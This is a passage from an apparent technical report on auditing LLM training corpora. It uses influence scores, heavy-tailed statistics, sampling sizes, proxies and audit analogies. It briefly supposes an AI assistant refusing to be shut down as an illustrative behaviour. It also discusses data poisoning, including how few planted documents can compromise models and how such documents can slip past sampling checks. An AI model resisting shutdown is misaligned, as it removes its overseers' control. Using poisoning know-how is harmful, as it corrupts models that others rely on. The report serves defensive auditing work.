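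In Taleb and Douady's simulation, which also used α = 1.1, the underestimate shrank slowly as the sample grew. The true share of the top 1 percent was 65.8 percent. With a thousand draws, the observed share averaged 40.5 percent, and a typical sample was further off, with a median of 36.8 percent. With 100 million draws, the observed share was still about 5 points too low on average.

A sample's total influence is right on average because the occasional sample with a huge document makes up for the many without one. The top documents' share of that total doesn't average out this way because it can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose the top documents in a sample hold 50 out of a total of 100. Adding a document with an influence of 100 raises their share from 50 to 75 percent. If the new document's influence were 1,000 instead, the share would rise to about 95 percent. Ten times as much influence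 adds only another 20 points, so the rare samples with huge documents can't raise the average share enough to make up for the rest.

Taleb and Douady conjecture from their simulations that the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−(α−1)). At α = 1.1, halving it would take about a thousand times as much data. This is close to their own figures, in which going from 100,000 to 100 million draws reduced the bias from about 12 points to 5.

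This can create false trends. If an auditor scores 10,000 documents one year and 10 million the next, the observed top share will probably rise even if the corpus hasn't changed. Splitting the data makes the bias worse. Taleb and Douady prove that measuring the top share separately in each part of a dataset and averaging the results, weighted by each part's total, gives a lower figure on average than measuring it in the combined data. An auditor who scores web pages, books and code separately should therefore combine the scores before calculating a top share.

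An error in α can make the fitted share much too high or much too low. The fitted share is still a better estimate than the observed share when the tail is heavy, because the auditor can see how uncertain it is, while the observed share looks precise but is usually too low.

### Negative influence

So far the calculation has covered only documents that make the behavior more likely. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) call these documents proponents, and call those that make it less likely opponents. Opponents can be common even for a measure that training is supposed to improve. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) tracked contributions to general prediction quality while training GPT-2, and found that about 16 percent of the training text had a negative value. Removing this text made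 training faster and the resulting model better. For a narrow behavior unrelated to most documents, the fraction with negative influence is probably much closer to half.

The top documents' share of the total signed influence is a problematic measure because that total depends on the scoring method. Garima and colleagues define a document's influence as the amount by which the loss on a response falls whenever training uses that document, so the influences of all documents add up exactly to the total fall in the loss. If a response's log-probability rose from −600 to −60 during training, the influences would add up to 540. The contributions that Wang and colleagues calculate have the same property.

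Influence-function scores, by contrast, add up to zero at the minimum of the average loss, whatever the behavior is. This is because the gradients of all the training documents add up to zero there, and each document's score is its gradient multiplied by the same fixed quantity, −∇fᵀH⁻¹. Real training stops short of the minimum, so the cancellation is only approximate. The signed total then mostly measures how incomplete the training was, and dividing by it would give a meaningless share because it is close to zero.

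Counting only positive influence also overstates the contribution of documents with small, random effects, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each of a billion documents has a random influence, positive or negative, with a standard deviation of one millionth. Their combined effect would typically be about 0.03, but the positive ones alone would add about 400 to T. This hardly affects the tail calculation, because none of these documents would come near a threshold of 0.0005. But because they inflate T, there is good reason to report the unseen-size share as a share of tail influence rather than of T.

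Large negative influences need their own tail fit, with a separate threshold and tail index. Brahimi and colleagues note that Peng's original estimator allowed for a heavy tail on each side. The auditor can reverse the signs of the negative scores and repeat the calculation to get a second unseen-size share for documents that suppress the behavior.

The auditor shouldn't subtract one tail from the other, because the net effect can hide documents with large, opposing influences. Suppose one unseen document has an influence of 5 on an assistant's refusal to be shut down, and another, perhaps a story about a robot that accepts being switched off, has an influence of −5. Their effects on the current model roughly cancel. But if the developer later filters out fiction about robots, the filter could remove the second document and leave the first, and the next model's refusal could become about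 150 times as likely. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports a milder case, in which removing the examples that contributed least to misalignment made the model more misaligned.

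## How many documents must be sampled

The examples so far sampled 5 million documents from a corpus of a billion. This sample is more than large enough for a rough estimate of the tail index, but far too small to be sure of finding one particular document. It can be adequate or far too small for estimating total influence, depending on how heavy the tail is.

### Finding at least one harmful document

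Suppose a corpus of N documents contains K harmful ones, and the auditor scores n documents at random. Each harmful document has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − n/N)^K

For a 95 percent chance, the auditor has to score a fraction 1 − 0.05^(1/K) of the corpus.

| Harmful documents (K) | Fraction to score for a 95% chance | Documents out of a billion | Chance that 5 million include one |
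|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950 million | 0.5% |
| 10 | 26% | 259 million | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 30 million | 39% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 12 million | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million | 99% |

The table includes a row for 250 because planting about that many documents was enough to compromise models in poisoning experiments. All the figures assume simple random sampling. An auditor who can guess where harmful documents are likely to be can do better by sampling those places more heavily.

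The formula slightly overstates the sample needed because it treats missing each of the K harmful documents as independent events. In a sample of fixed size, missing one harmful document makes it slightly more likely that the sample includes another. Aslam, Popa and Rivest's *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit* corrects for this almost exactly by subtracting (K − 1)/2 from N before multiplying by the fraction. With 250 harmful documents in a billion, the correction reduces the sample by one or two documents.

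They developed the correction for election audits, in which officials recount the ballots from randomly chosen precincts. An election auditor can work out K from the margin of victory. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) gives the example of a candidate who wins by 1 percent in a county with 400 precincts. If a cheat wouldn't dare change more than 20 percent of the votes in any precinct, reversing the result would take at least 10 precincts, and officials would need to recount 103 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A data auditor has no margin of victory and has to get K from experiments on how few documents can cause the behavior.

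Rivest also warns against rules such as "check 1 percent". A 1 percent sample is large enough only if there are about 300 or more bad items. If the number of documents an attacker needs stays the same as corpora grow, the sample an auditor needs grows with the corpus. Finding one of 250 documents among 10 billion would take a sample of about 120 million.

Attribution scores are less reliable than the test Rivest assumes, which always recognizes a bad item. If scoring exposed only half of the harmful documents sampled, the auditor would need 24 million documents instead of 12 million to find one of the 250. If there were only one harmful document, scoring the whole corpus would give a 50 percent chance of finding it.

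Finding one document is also much easier than finding them all. The auditor would have to score 99.98 percent of the corpus to have a 95 percent chance of including all 250. A random sample can therefore reveal that somebody has planted documents, but the auditor can't rely on it to find every one for removal.

### What a clean sample rules out

If the auditor finds nothing harmful, the same reasoning limits how many harmful documents there could be. Let p be the fraction of the corpus that is harmful. The chance that n random documents are all clean is about (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, and since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3,

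upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who report no complications from a new procedure. By this rule, a surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can't rule out a death rate of 1 percent.

If a sample of a million documents from a corpus of a billion contains no harmful ones, the corpus could therefore still contain up to about 3,000, which is 12 times the 250 in the table. With a clean sample of five million, the limit is about 600. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the limits rise to 4,600 and 920.

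The limit applies to the number of harmful documents, not their influence. Six hundred documents could account for a trivial amount of the influence or most of it, and the auditor cannot estimate how much without the tail index.

### Estimating the tail index

The standard error of the Hill estimator is α/√k, where k is the number of exceedances. A relative standard error of 10 percent therefore requires about 100 exceedances for any α. If 1 document in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, as in the running example, the auditor must score about a million documents.

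| Standard error, as a share of α | Exceedances | Documents to score | 95% interval if the estimate is 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 250,000 | 0.78–1.78 |
| 10% | 100 | 1 million | 1.03–1.53 |
| 5% | 400 | 4 million | 1.15–1.41 |
| 2% | 2,500 | 25 million | 1.23–1.33 |

This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, so a sample of a million documents gives the same precision whether the corpus contains a billion documents or 100 billion.

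Published precision figures can mislead because the same error is a smaller percentage of the density exponent than of the tail index. Clauset and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 simulated values with a density exponent of 2.5 and estimated it as 2.50, with an error of about 0.015. That error is 0.6 percent of the density exponent but 1 percent of the tail index, which is 1.5.

The precision an auditor needs depends on which values of α would lead to different conclusions. With a 5 percent chance of error either way, distinguishing an α of 1.1 from 1.5 takes about 110 exceedances, and distinguishing 1.1 from 1.28 takes about 470. Distinguishing 1.1 from 1, the value at which expected influence becomes infinite, takes about 1,200 exceedances, or 12 million documents.

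The numbers in the table are closer to minimums than to recommendations, because they were calculated on the assumption that the tail is already a pure power law at the threshold. If it isn't, the auditor has to raise the threshold as the sample grows, so exceedances accumulate more slowly than documents. When the tail settles into a power law fairly quickly (|ρ| = 1 in the earlier notation), the best number of exceedances grows as n^(2/3), and halving the error takes 8 times as many documents instead of 4. When it settles slowly (|ρ| = 0.25), halving the error takes 64 times as many.

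### Estimating total influence

The obvious way to estimate total influence is to add up the sample and multiply by N/n. If the variance is finite, the error shrinks as 1/√n, and halving it takes 4 times as many documents. If α is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks only as

n^(−(1−1/α))

so halving it takes 2^(α/(α−1)) times as many. That is 8 times at α = 1.5, about 24 times at 1.28, and about 2,000 times at 1.1. Starting from 5 million documents, an auditor facing the heaviest of these tails would run out of corpus long before halving the error.

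Single documents dominate the error. The largest of n draws from a Pareto distribution is roughly m·n^(1/α), where m is the minimum value, so it adds about m·n^(1/α−1) to the sample average. When α is below 2, this contribution shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the rate at which ordinary variation averages out. The accuracy of the estimate then depends mostly on which of the few documents with the largest values are in the sample.

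In the running example with α = 1.1, the sample's exceedances should have a combined influence of 2.75, and the largest should have an influence of about 0.14. But about 1 sample in 13 will include a document with an influence above 1.4. When the sample is scaled up to the whole corpus, that one document adds at least 280 to the estimate of the tail's total influence, which has an expected value of 550. Most samples contain no such document, and their estimates tend to be too low.

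A better formula alone can't fix this. Suppose two corpora of a billion documents are identical except that 200 documents have an influence of 10 in one and zero in the other. Their total influence differs by 2,000, but about 37 percent of samples of 5 million documents would contain none of the 200, and the auditor would then see the same data from either corpus.

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) uses a pair of distributions like this to prove limits on how accurate any estimator of an average can be. If the auditor knows only that the moment of order 1 + a is finite, for some a between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(−a/(1+a)). For a power law, 1 + a can be any value below α, and as it approaches α, this rate approaches the slow rate above.

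Lugosi and Mendelson also describe a method that achieves the best possible rate. It splits the sample into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. This limits the effect of a single extreme document, but it works poorly for an audit because most groups would contain none of the rare influential documents, so the median would tend to be too low.

*Optimal Mean Estimation without a Variance* (2020) extends the idea to many averages at once. In its example, each rare large value affects only one average, and a sample has about a one in five chance of including any particular large value. Similarly, if an auditor scores each sampled document for hundreds of behaviors, the sample may be adequate for most behaviors but miss the document that matters for one.

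Taleb's estimates are much more pessimistic. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) calculates that, to reach the same accuracy, averaging data with a tail index of about 1.14 takes more than a billion times as many observations as averaging data from a bell curve. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* equates 10^11 observations from an "80/20" Pareto distribution with 30 from a bell curve. These figures appear to be far too high. The 2018 paper counts two samples as equivalent if their average errors are equal once both distributions are on the same scale, but its shortcut formula doesn't follow from that definition. Applying the definition directly gives one to two million observations to match 30 from a bell curve, which is still tens of thousands of times as many.

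### The Pareto k diagnostic

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) presents a practical test for whether a sample is large enough for importance sampling, a simulation method that estimates an average under one distribution by weighting draws from another. A few very large weights can dominate the result, much as a few documents can dominate total influence. The paper's method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights and replaces them with values typical of the fitted curve, capped at the largest weight in the original sample.

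The diagnostic is the fitted shape, which they call k. It is the same quantity as ξ in the tail fit, so it equals 1/α (and has nothing to do with the number of exceedances). For a sample of S draws, they consider the estimate reliable if

ξ < min(1 − 1/log₁₀(S), 0.7)

The first limit concerns sample size. For heavy tails the error shrinks as S^(ξ−1), and requiring this factor to be at most one tenth gives

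minimum S = 10^(1/(1−ξ)) = 10^(α/(α−1))

This comes to 1,000 draws at α = 1.5, about 37,000 at α = 1.28, and 10^11 at α = 1.1. Vehtari and colleagues call the choice of one tenth a rule of thumb. For simple averages of exact Pareto data, it corresponds to an average error of 11 to 15 percent of the true mean at these three values of α.

The limit of 0.7, which corresponds to a tail index of about 1.43, marks the point above which bias exceeds random error at any sample size. Replacing the largest weights makes the variance finite but biases the estimate, because the replacements can't represent values larger than any in the sample. The usual margin of error doesn't include this bias, so it is about right only below 0.7, where random error is larger. Above 0.7, more data would still improve the estimate, but the auditor would have trouble telling how far off it was. This limit replaces the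 first one once S exceeds about 2,000. According to R Documentation's *pareto-k-diagnostic*, earlier advice used fixed limits of 0.5 and 0.7 for all sample sizes.

If the exponents that Grosse and colleagues published are density exponents, ξ is 0.64 for the water query, 0.78 for shutdown and 0.91 for paperclips, so only the water query has a ξ below 0.7. If they are tail indices, ξ is well below 0.7 for all three.

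Even this is too optimistic, because the minimum sample sizes apply only when every draw comes from a Pareto distribution. In the running example, only 1 document in 10,000 belongs to the Pareto tail, so a sample of 1,000 documents would probably contain no exceedances. For estimating tail influence, it therefore makes more sense to count only the exceedances as draws. With 500 exceedances, the limit on ξ falls to 0.63, and the water query narrowly fails too.

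The table applies the rule this way and compares it with the tail-fit method from the previous section, which multiplies the number of exceedances, k, by their fitted average, αu/(α − 1). The relative standard error of the tail-fit estimate is about √(1 + 1/(α−1)²)/√k, so halving the error always takes 4 times as many exceedances.

| Tail index α | Sample increase that halves the error when scaling up | Exceedances needed when scaling up (Pareto k rule) | Exceedances needed with a tail fit (10% standard error) |
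|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 2,000 times | 10^11 | 10,000 |
| 1.28 | about 24 times | 37,000 | 1,400 |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1,000 | 500 |

If 1 in 10,000 documents exceeds the threshold, the top row requires scoring 10^15 documents (a million times the size of the corpus) without a tail model and 100 million with one. The tail model needs fewer documents because it assumes that unsampled documents follow the same power law as sampled ones, so the extra precision is real only if that assumption holds.

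The minimum sample size is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of ξ. Stan's software guide *pareto diagnostics* shows this with simulated data. For a distribution with a tail index of 1.5, the true minimum is 1,000, but the estimate was 1,735 from 4,000 draws and 560 from a subset of 400. For a distribution with an index of 1, no sample is large enough, but 400 draws gave a finite minimum of about 2 × 10^18. An auditor should treat these minimums as order-of-magnitude estimates.

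Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that a thick-tailed distribution can look thin-tailed in most samples. They call such examples artificial and report that, except in very small samples, they haven't met one in practice. That is reassuring for simulations, which have no adversary, but an attacker who plants a few very influential documents in a corpus creates just this kind of distribution.

### What the scoring costs

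Scoring a document means calculating its gradient, which takes about as much computation as training on it once. A common rule of thumb is 6 operations per parameter per token. For a model with 52 billion parameters and a document of 512 tokens, that comes to 1.6 × 10^14 operations, or about 0.4 seconds on a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The table uses these assumptions and a corpus of a billion documents.

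| Goal | Documents to score | Share of corpus | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail index, 10% error | 1 million | 0.1% | 110 |
| One of 250 harmful documents, 95% chance | 12 million | 1.2% | 1,300 |
| Tail influence at α = 1.1, tail fit, 10% error | 100 million | 10% | 11,000 |
| A single harmful document, 95% chance | 950 million | 95% | 105,000 |

At $3 per chip-hour, the cost would range from a few hundred dollars to over $300,000. Fitting the curvature would add a one-time cost, but the auditor could spread the total over many behaviors. If the model was trained once on each document, auditing a given share of the corpus would take roughly the same share of the original training compute.

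A billion documents of this length contain only about 500 billion tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would have about 29 billion documents. Estimating the tail index would still take a million documents and 110 chip-hours, but finding one of 250 harmful documents would take about 350 million documents and 39,000 chip-hours.

Estimating the tail index with an 810-million-parameter model instead would take about one sixty-fourth of the computation, but the estimate would be useful only if the tail has a similar shape in both models.

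## Searching where influential documents are likely to be

Random sampling takes a lot of computation because nearly all the sampled documents have almost no influence on the behavior. An auditor can often do better by using a proxy, a quick calculation, to choose which documents to score properly. The auditor runs the proxy on the whole corpus, then calculates gradients mainly for the documents that rank highly.

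### What can serve as a proxy

The simplest proxy counts the words a document shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words. Embedding models compare meaning instead of wording, and harmfulness classifiers rate how dangerous a text looks. An auditor could also use attribution scores from a smaller model. *Influcoder* (2026) describes a compact text encoder trained to reproduce the influence rankings computed from a larger model's gradients.

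A document can be relevant to a behavior without having much influence on it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared two proxies, keyword search and embedding search, with a gradient-based search of all 365 million passages used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. For about 5,400 factual questions, they took the top ten passages from each method, trained the finished model for one step on each passage, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The average rise was 2.11 percentage points for the gradient method, 0.83 for keywords and 0.54 for embeddings. But keywords were much better at finding passages that stated the fact, with at least one in the top ten for 84.5 percent of the questions, compared with 51.5 percent for the gradient method.

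Harmfulness is also an imperfect guide to influence. When half of the advice in the training data was good, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that the WildGuard classifier would rate a random example of bad advice as more harmful than a random example of good advice 99.98 percent of the time. Influence scores would rank the bad example higher about 92 percent of the time, yet they were at least as good for choosing which examples to remove. The researchers also had a language model rate examples for qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence. These ratings correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by them changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did.

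Evidence is mixed on whether small models can show which documents influence large ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets. The loss of a model trained with 175 times less compute than the largest explained 99 percent of the variation in the largest model's loss across datasets on one test set, but only 65 percent on another. This is encouraging for comparing whole datasets, but an audit needs to compare individual documents. The paper compares individual training examples only for image classifiers. Scores from a classifier 1,000 times smaller predicted the large one's behavior nearly as well as the large one's own scores did, although both predicted it poorly (the correlations were about 0.19 and 0.21). Ruis and colleagues found almost no correlation between the document scores of two language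 models, one only five times larger than the other.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

An imperfect proxy can still save a lot of work, as long as every document keeps some chance of selection and the auditor knows what that chance is. If document d has a probability π(d) of being scored, the auditor divides its influence by π(d) before adding it to the total:

estimated T = Σ max(I(d), 0)/π(d), summed over the scored documents

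A document with a 1 in 4 chance of selection therefore counts four times if the auditor scores it and zero times if the auditor doesn't. On average it counts once, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the proxy is. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) credits this method, inverse probability weighting, to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

Suppose a proxy flags 10 million documents in a corpus of a billion. The auditor can afford to score 5 million and divides them equally, so each flagged document has a 1 in 4 chance of selection and each unflagged one has a 1 in 396 chance. The positive influences add up to 50 in the flagged sample and 0.25 in the unflagged sample. The estimated total is

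4 × 50 + 396 × 0.25 = 299

Suppose the unflagged sample had included one more document, with an influence of 1. The estimate would be 695, and more than half of it would come from that document.

| Where a document with an influence of 1 is | Chance of being scored | Added to the estimate if scored | Standard deviation it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged pile | 1 in 4 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Corpus sampled uniformly | 1 in 200 | 200 | 14 |
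| Unflagged pile | 1 in 396 | 396 | 20 |

Using the proxy greatly reduces the error from influential documents it flags, but slightly increases the error from those it misses. If the unflagged pile contained 50 documents like this one, 88 percent of audits would include none of them and give totals about 50 too low. Another 11 percent would include exactly one and give totals about 350 too high.

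Leaving out such a document as a fluke would make the estimate too low on average. It is better to report the total with and without the document, then search for others like it. The weighted total shouldn't include documents from that search, since the auditor didn't choose them with known probabilities.

The tail fit needs the same weights. With w = 1/π(d), the Hill estimator becomes

α̂ = Σw / Σ w·ln(x/u)

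Suppose the auditor finds 490 exceedances in the flagged sample and 10 in the unflagged sample. The 490 represent about 1,960 documents in the corpus and the 10 represent about 3,960, so the estimate depends mostly on the 10. For a weighted average, the effective number of observations is (Σw)²/Σw², which is only about 22 here. The standard error would be about 21 percent of α, compared with 4.5 percent for 500 equally weighted exceedances. A proxy can therefore help the auditor find many more influential documents without making the estimate of the whole corpus's tail much more precise.

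An auditor can also use the proxy to predict each document's influence, add up the predictions for the whole corpus, and use the scored documents to correct the total. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) reports that combining predictions with well-chosen samples can reduce the data needed by over 80 percent compared with classical methods. It is best to sample most heavily where the predictions are likely to be furthest off, but *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that a model's uncertainty is hard to measure. This is a serious problem for an audit, because the proxy may confidently predict that the most important documents are harmless.

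### Keyword filtering compared with scanning

Many searches skip the weighting and cover only the documents the proxy ranks highest. Grosse and colleagues tried this before they scanned unfiltered text, calculating influence only for the 10,000 passages with the highest keyword scores for each query.

The filter saved a lot of computation and turned up some informative passages, but it biased the results. If two queries had different influential passages, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had learned the two responses from different text or the keywords had simply matched different text. The filter also tended to exclude passages that shared a query's theme but not its wording, which were some of the most interesting influential passages for the larger models.

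They used their fitted power laws to decide how much unfiltered text to scan instead. For each query, they asked how many random passages they would need to score to find ten at least as influential as the filter's top ten. If x is the influence of the tenth-best filtered passage, the answer is

passages to scan = 10·(n/k)·(x/u)^α

In the running example, 1 document in 10,000 exceeds u = 0.0005. If x were 0.01, the auditor would need to scan about 4.6 million documents at α = 1.28 and about 93 million at α = 2.28. Grosse and colleagues estimated that scanning about 5 million documents would be enough for most queries, and they scanned at least 10 million in their later experiments.

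For a single query, filtering therefore needed about 500 times fewer gradients than a scan of 5 million passages. But the filter has to select a new set of passages for each query, while one scan can serve hundreds of queries. At 500 queries, the two methods would need about the same number of gradients.

The same estimate suggests that a filter can return very relevant documents and still miss nearly all the influential ones. If 5 million random passages contain ten that match the filter's top ten in influence, a corpus of a billion contains about 2,000. A filter that searched that whole corpus and kept 10,000 passages would have found ten of the 2,000. Grosse and colleagues did not measure this; it is a calculation. Weighting can't correct for the missed documents, because they had no chance of selection once the filter discarded them.

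### How much a poor proxy costs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, worked out how large a sample needs to be when it comes from the wrong distribution. In an audit, the ideal would be to draw documents with probability proportional to their influence. Every scored document would then give the same value of I(d)/π(d), and a single one would reveal the total. Let ν(d) be this ideal probability and μ(d) the probability that the auditor actually uses for each draw. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

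D = Σ ν(d)·ln(ν(d)/μ(d))

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the required sample size is roughly e^D, provided that ln(ν/μ) doesn't vary much among the documents that hold most of the influence. With far fewer draws, the estimate will probably be badly wrong.

Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus of a billion share all the influence equally. The ideal design would pick each of them with probability 1 in 1,000, while uniform sampling picks each with probability 1 in a billion. The ratio of these probabilities is a million, so D is 13.8 and the auditor needs roughly a million draws. A proxy that made these documents 20 times as likely to be picked would lower D to 10.8 and the sample to about 50,000. If the proxy instead made them 20 times less likely to be picked, D would rise to 16.8 and the auditor would need about 20 million draws, 20 times as many as with uniform sampling.

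A simple safeguard is to draw half of the sample uniformly. Every document is then at least half as likely to be drawn as it would be under uniform sampling. This adds at most ln 2 to D, so even a terrible proxy can only double the required sample. A good proxy would still provide most of its benefit.

The theorem is less useful when influence has a heavy tail. For uniform sampling from a Pareto tail with α = 1.1, D is 7.6, which suggests a sample of about 2,000 exceedances. But ln(ν/μ) has a standard deviation of 10, and e^10 is about 22,000, so the sample needed could be thousands of times larger.

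Auditors can't safely use the sample's own variance to decide whether they have scored enough documents. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the estimated variance will probably fall below any chosen tolerance by a sample size that depends only on that tolerance, even if an accurate estimate needs a far larger sample. They suggest measuring the largest single weight as a share of the sample's total weight, and sampling until the expected share is below a threshold such as 1 percent.

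But they give an example where their check fails. In an audit, the equivalent would be one document holding slightly more than half of the total influence, with all the others sharing the rest equally. Until the auditor draws that document, every weight is the same and the largest share is tiny, so the check passes even though the estimate is about half the true total. Like the Pareto k diagnostic, this check can use only the documents in the sample, so it can easily miss a planted document.

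### What financial auditors do

Financial auditors have sampled by size for decades. In monetary unit sampling, the auditor in effect selects individual dollars at random and checks the transaction that each one belongs to, so a $100,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 invoice. The accountants' professional body ACCA calls this a value-weighted selection in its guide *Audit sampling*. A transaction recorded at zero can never be selected this way, and AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition* says that auditors test zero and negative balances separately. A data auditor should do the same with documents that the proxy scores at zero.

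*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu et al., 2023) develops a version with strict statistical guarantees. Each transaction has a known recorded value, and an unknown fraction of that value, from 0 to 1, is misstated. The auditor wants to estimate the misstated fraction of the total value, within a chosen margin and at a chosen confidence level, by checking as few transactions as possible.

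The method produces a confidence interval after every transaction, and with 95 percent confidence, the true value lies inside all of the intervals. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. An ordinary confidence interval loses its guarantee if the auditor keeps checking it and stops when it looks good.

The intervals come from imaginary bets. For each possible answer m, a gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the answer is not m, at odds that would be fair if the answer were m. If m is the true value, the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor therefore rules out any m whose gambler reaches $20, and the remaining values form the interval.

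The method can also use an AI system's predictions of which transactions are wrong. If the auditor knows that every prediction is within, say, 10 percent of the truth, the predictions can directly determine the sampling probabilities. If not, Shekhar and colleagues keep sampling by recorded value and use the predictions only to adjust the results. For example, if the predictions are informative and the sampled transactions have higher predicted errors than average, the method lowers the estimate. The size of this adjustment is estimated from earlier transactions and shrinks toward zero if the predictions are useless. In simulations, good predictions greatly reduced the number of transactions to check.

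A data auditor would like all of these properties, but influence breaks several of the assumptions behind them:

- **Bounded values.** An invoice for $1,000 can't be overstated by more than $1,000, so no small transaction can hide a huge error. A document has no recorded value that limits its influence.
- **Exact checks.** Shekhar and colleagues assume that checking a transaction reveals its true value, but an attribution score is only an estimate. The guarantee would apply to the total of the scores, which may not be the total influence.
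- **Known accuracy.** A proxy could predict almost no influence for a document that has a lot, so the auditor can't assume that every prediction is within 10 percent of the truth.

The biggest problem is the lack of a useful upper bound on each document's influence. A response's log-probability limits influence, but for a log-probability of −30 the limit is 30, which is too high to help. If 5 million random documents from a corpus of a billion showed no influence, up to 600 others could still be influential, and at 30 each their total influence would be 18,000. The tail influence in the running example was only 550, even at α = 1.1.

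Without a cap on each document's influence, the auditor can still get a valid lower limit on total influence, but not the upper limit needed to show that a corpus is safe. The lower limit relies on a gambler who bets that the total is higher than m. Positive influence can't fall below zero, so this gambler's loss on each document is limited. The upper limit relies on a gambler who bets that the total is lower than m, and who could lose more than all their money on a single document with enormous influence.

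### Sampling the rejected pile

Lawyers often have to find every document relevant to a case among millions of company files. They use search software to choose what to read, so they need to know how many relevant documents it missed. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes two common measures. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found, and elusion is the share of unread documents that are relevant. Lawyers can estimate elusion by reading a random sample of the unread documents.

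Samples that are large enough for a lawsuit may be too small for a data audit. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. If an auditor sampled 2,399 of 990 million rejected documents and found nothing harmful, there could still be more than a million harmful documents among those rejected.

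Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, proved that examining the selected documents, however many, provides no guarantee about the rejected ones, so the auditor has to sample the rejected ones directly. To show that fewer than m of N₀ rejected documents are relevant, any valid method has to examine on the order of N₀/m of the rejected documents, even if it chooses each one based on what it has already found.

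A filter therefore barely reduces the work of ruling out harmful documents. To show with 95 percent confidence that the 990 million documents it rejected include fewer than 250 harmful ones, an auditor would have to check a random sample of about 12 million and find none. The sample would be almost the same size without the filter, because the rejected documents still make up 99 percent of the corpus.

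A search can also have a low elusion rate but poor recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which 1 percent of all items are relevant and an audit shows that missed relevant items make up at most 0.5 percent of the collection. The search could still have missed half of the relevant items.

The auditor also needs to settle on a filter before drawing a fresh sample to test it. Lewis and colleagues show that testing a search repeatedly and stopping when it first passes makes it look better than it is. In their simplest example, reviewers set aside a random sample of relevant documents and stop searching once they have found half of that sample. With a sample of ten from a large collection, they will have found only about 45 percent of all the relevant documents on average. Similarly, a data auditor might find a harmful document in a sample of the rejected pile, add its keywords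 to the filter, and check the same sample again. The new filter would pass, but only because the auditor had designed it to catch that document.

### Comparing two detectors

Capture-recapture estimates what two searches missed from how much their results overlap. Ecologists use it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to count cases that appear in incomplete records. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the standard formula:

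estimated total = (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both

Suppose a keyword search finds 60 influential documents, an embedding search finds 50, and 20 appear in both lists. The embedding search found 20 of the keyword search's 60, or one third. If its 50 documents are also one third of all the influential documents, there are 150 in total. The two searches found 90 different documents between them, so 60 remain unfound.

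This assumes that the searches are independent, so that a document found by one search is no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. Keyword and embedding searches probably would not be independent, because both look for resemblance to the query. Suppose there were another 150 influential documents that neither search could find, such as stories that share the query's theme but none of its vocabulary or subject matter. The lists and the estimate of 150 would stay the same, but the true total would be 300, with 210 documents unfound instead of 60.

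Partial blind spots cause the same problem. Suppose 100 documents are easy to find and 100 are hard. The keyword search finds 60 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones, while the embedding search finds 50 and 10. Even if the searches are independent within each group, both will find about 30 of the same easy documents and 1 of the same hard ones. The formula then gives 70 × 60 / 31, or about 135, when the true total is 200. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* notes more generally that differences in how easy individuals are to find create a positive dependence between lists.

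False positives instead raise the estimate. Suppose 20 documents on each list had no real influence, and none of them were on both lists. The lists would then have 40 and 30 influential documents, with 20 on both, so the estimate would fall from 150 to 60. The auditor should therefore check the influence of every document before counting it.

An auditor can't tell from two lists alone whether they are independent. With three, the auditor can compare the estimates from each pair. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* did this for breast cancer cases in three sets of records, and the pairs gave estimates of 766, 814 and 958. The highest came from two sources that were not independent, since a case in one was less likely to appear in the other. Merging those two and comparing them with the third gave an estimate of 803. But a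 third list doesn't help with documents that all three detectors miss.

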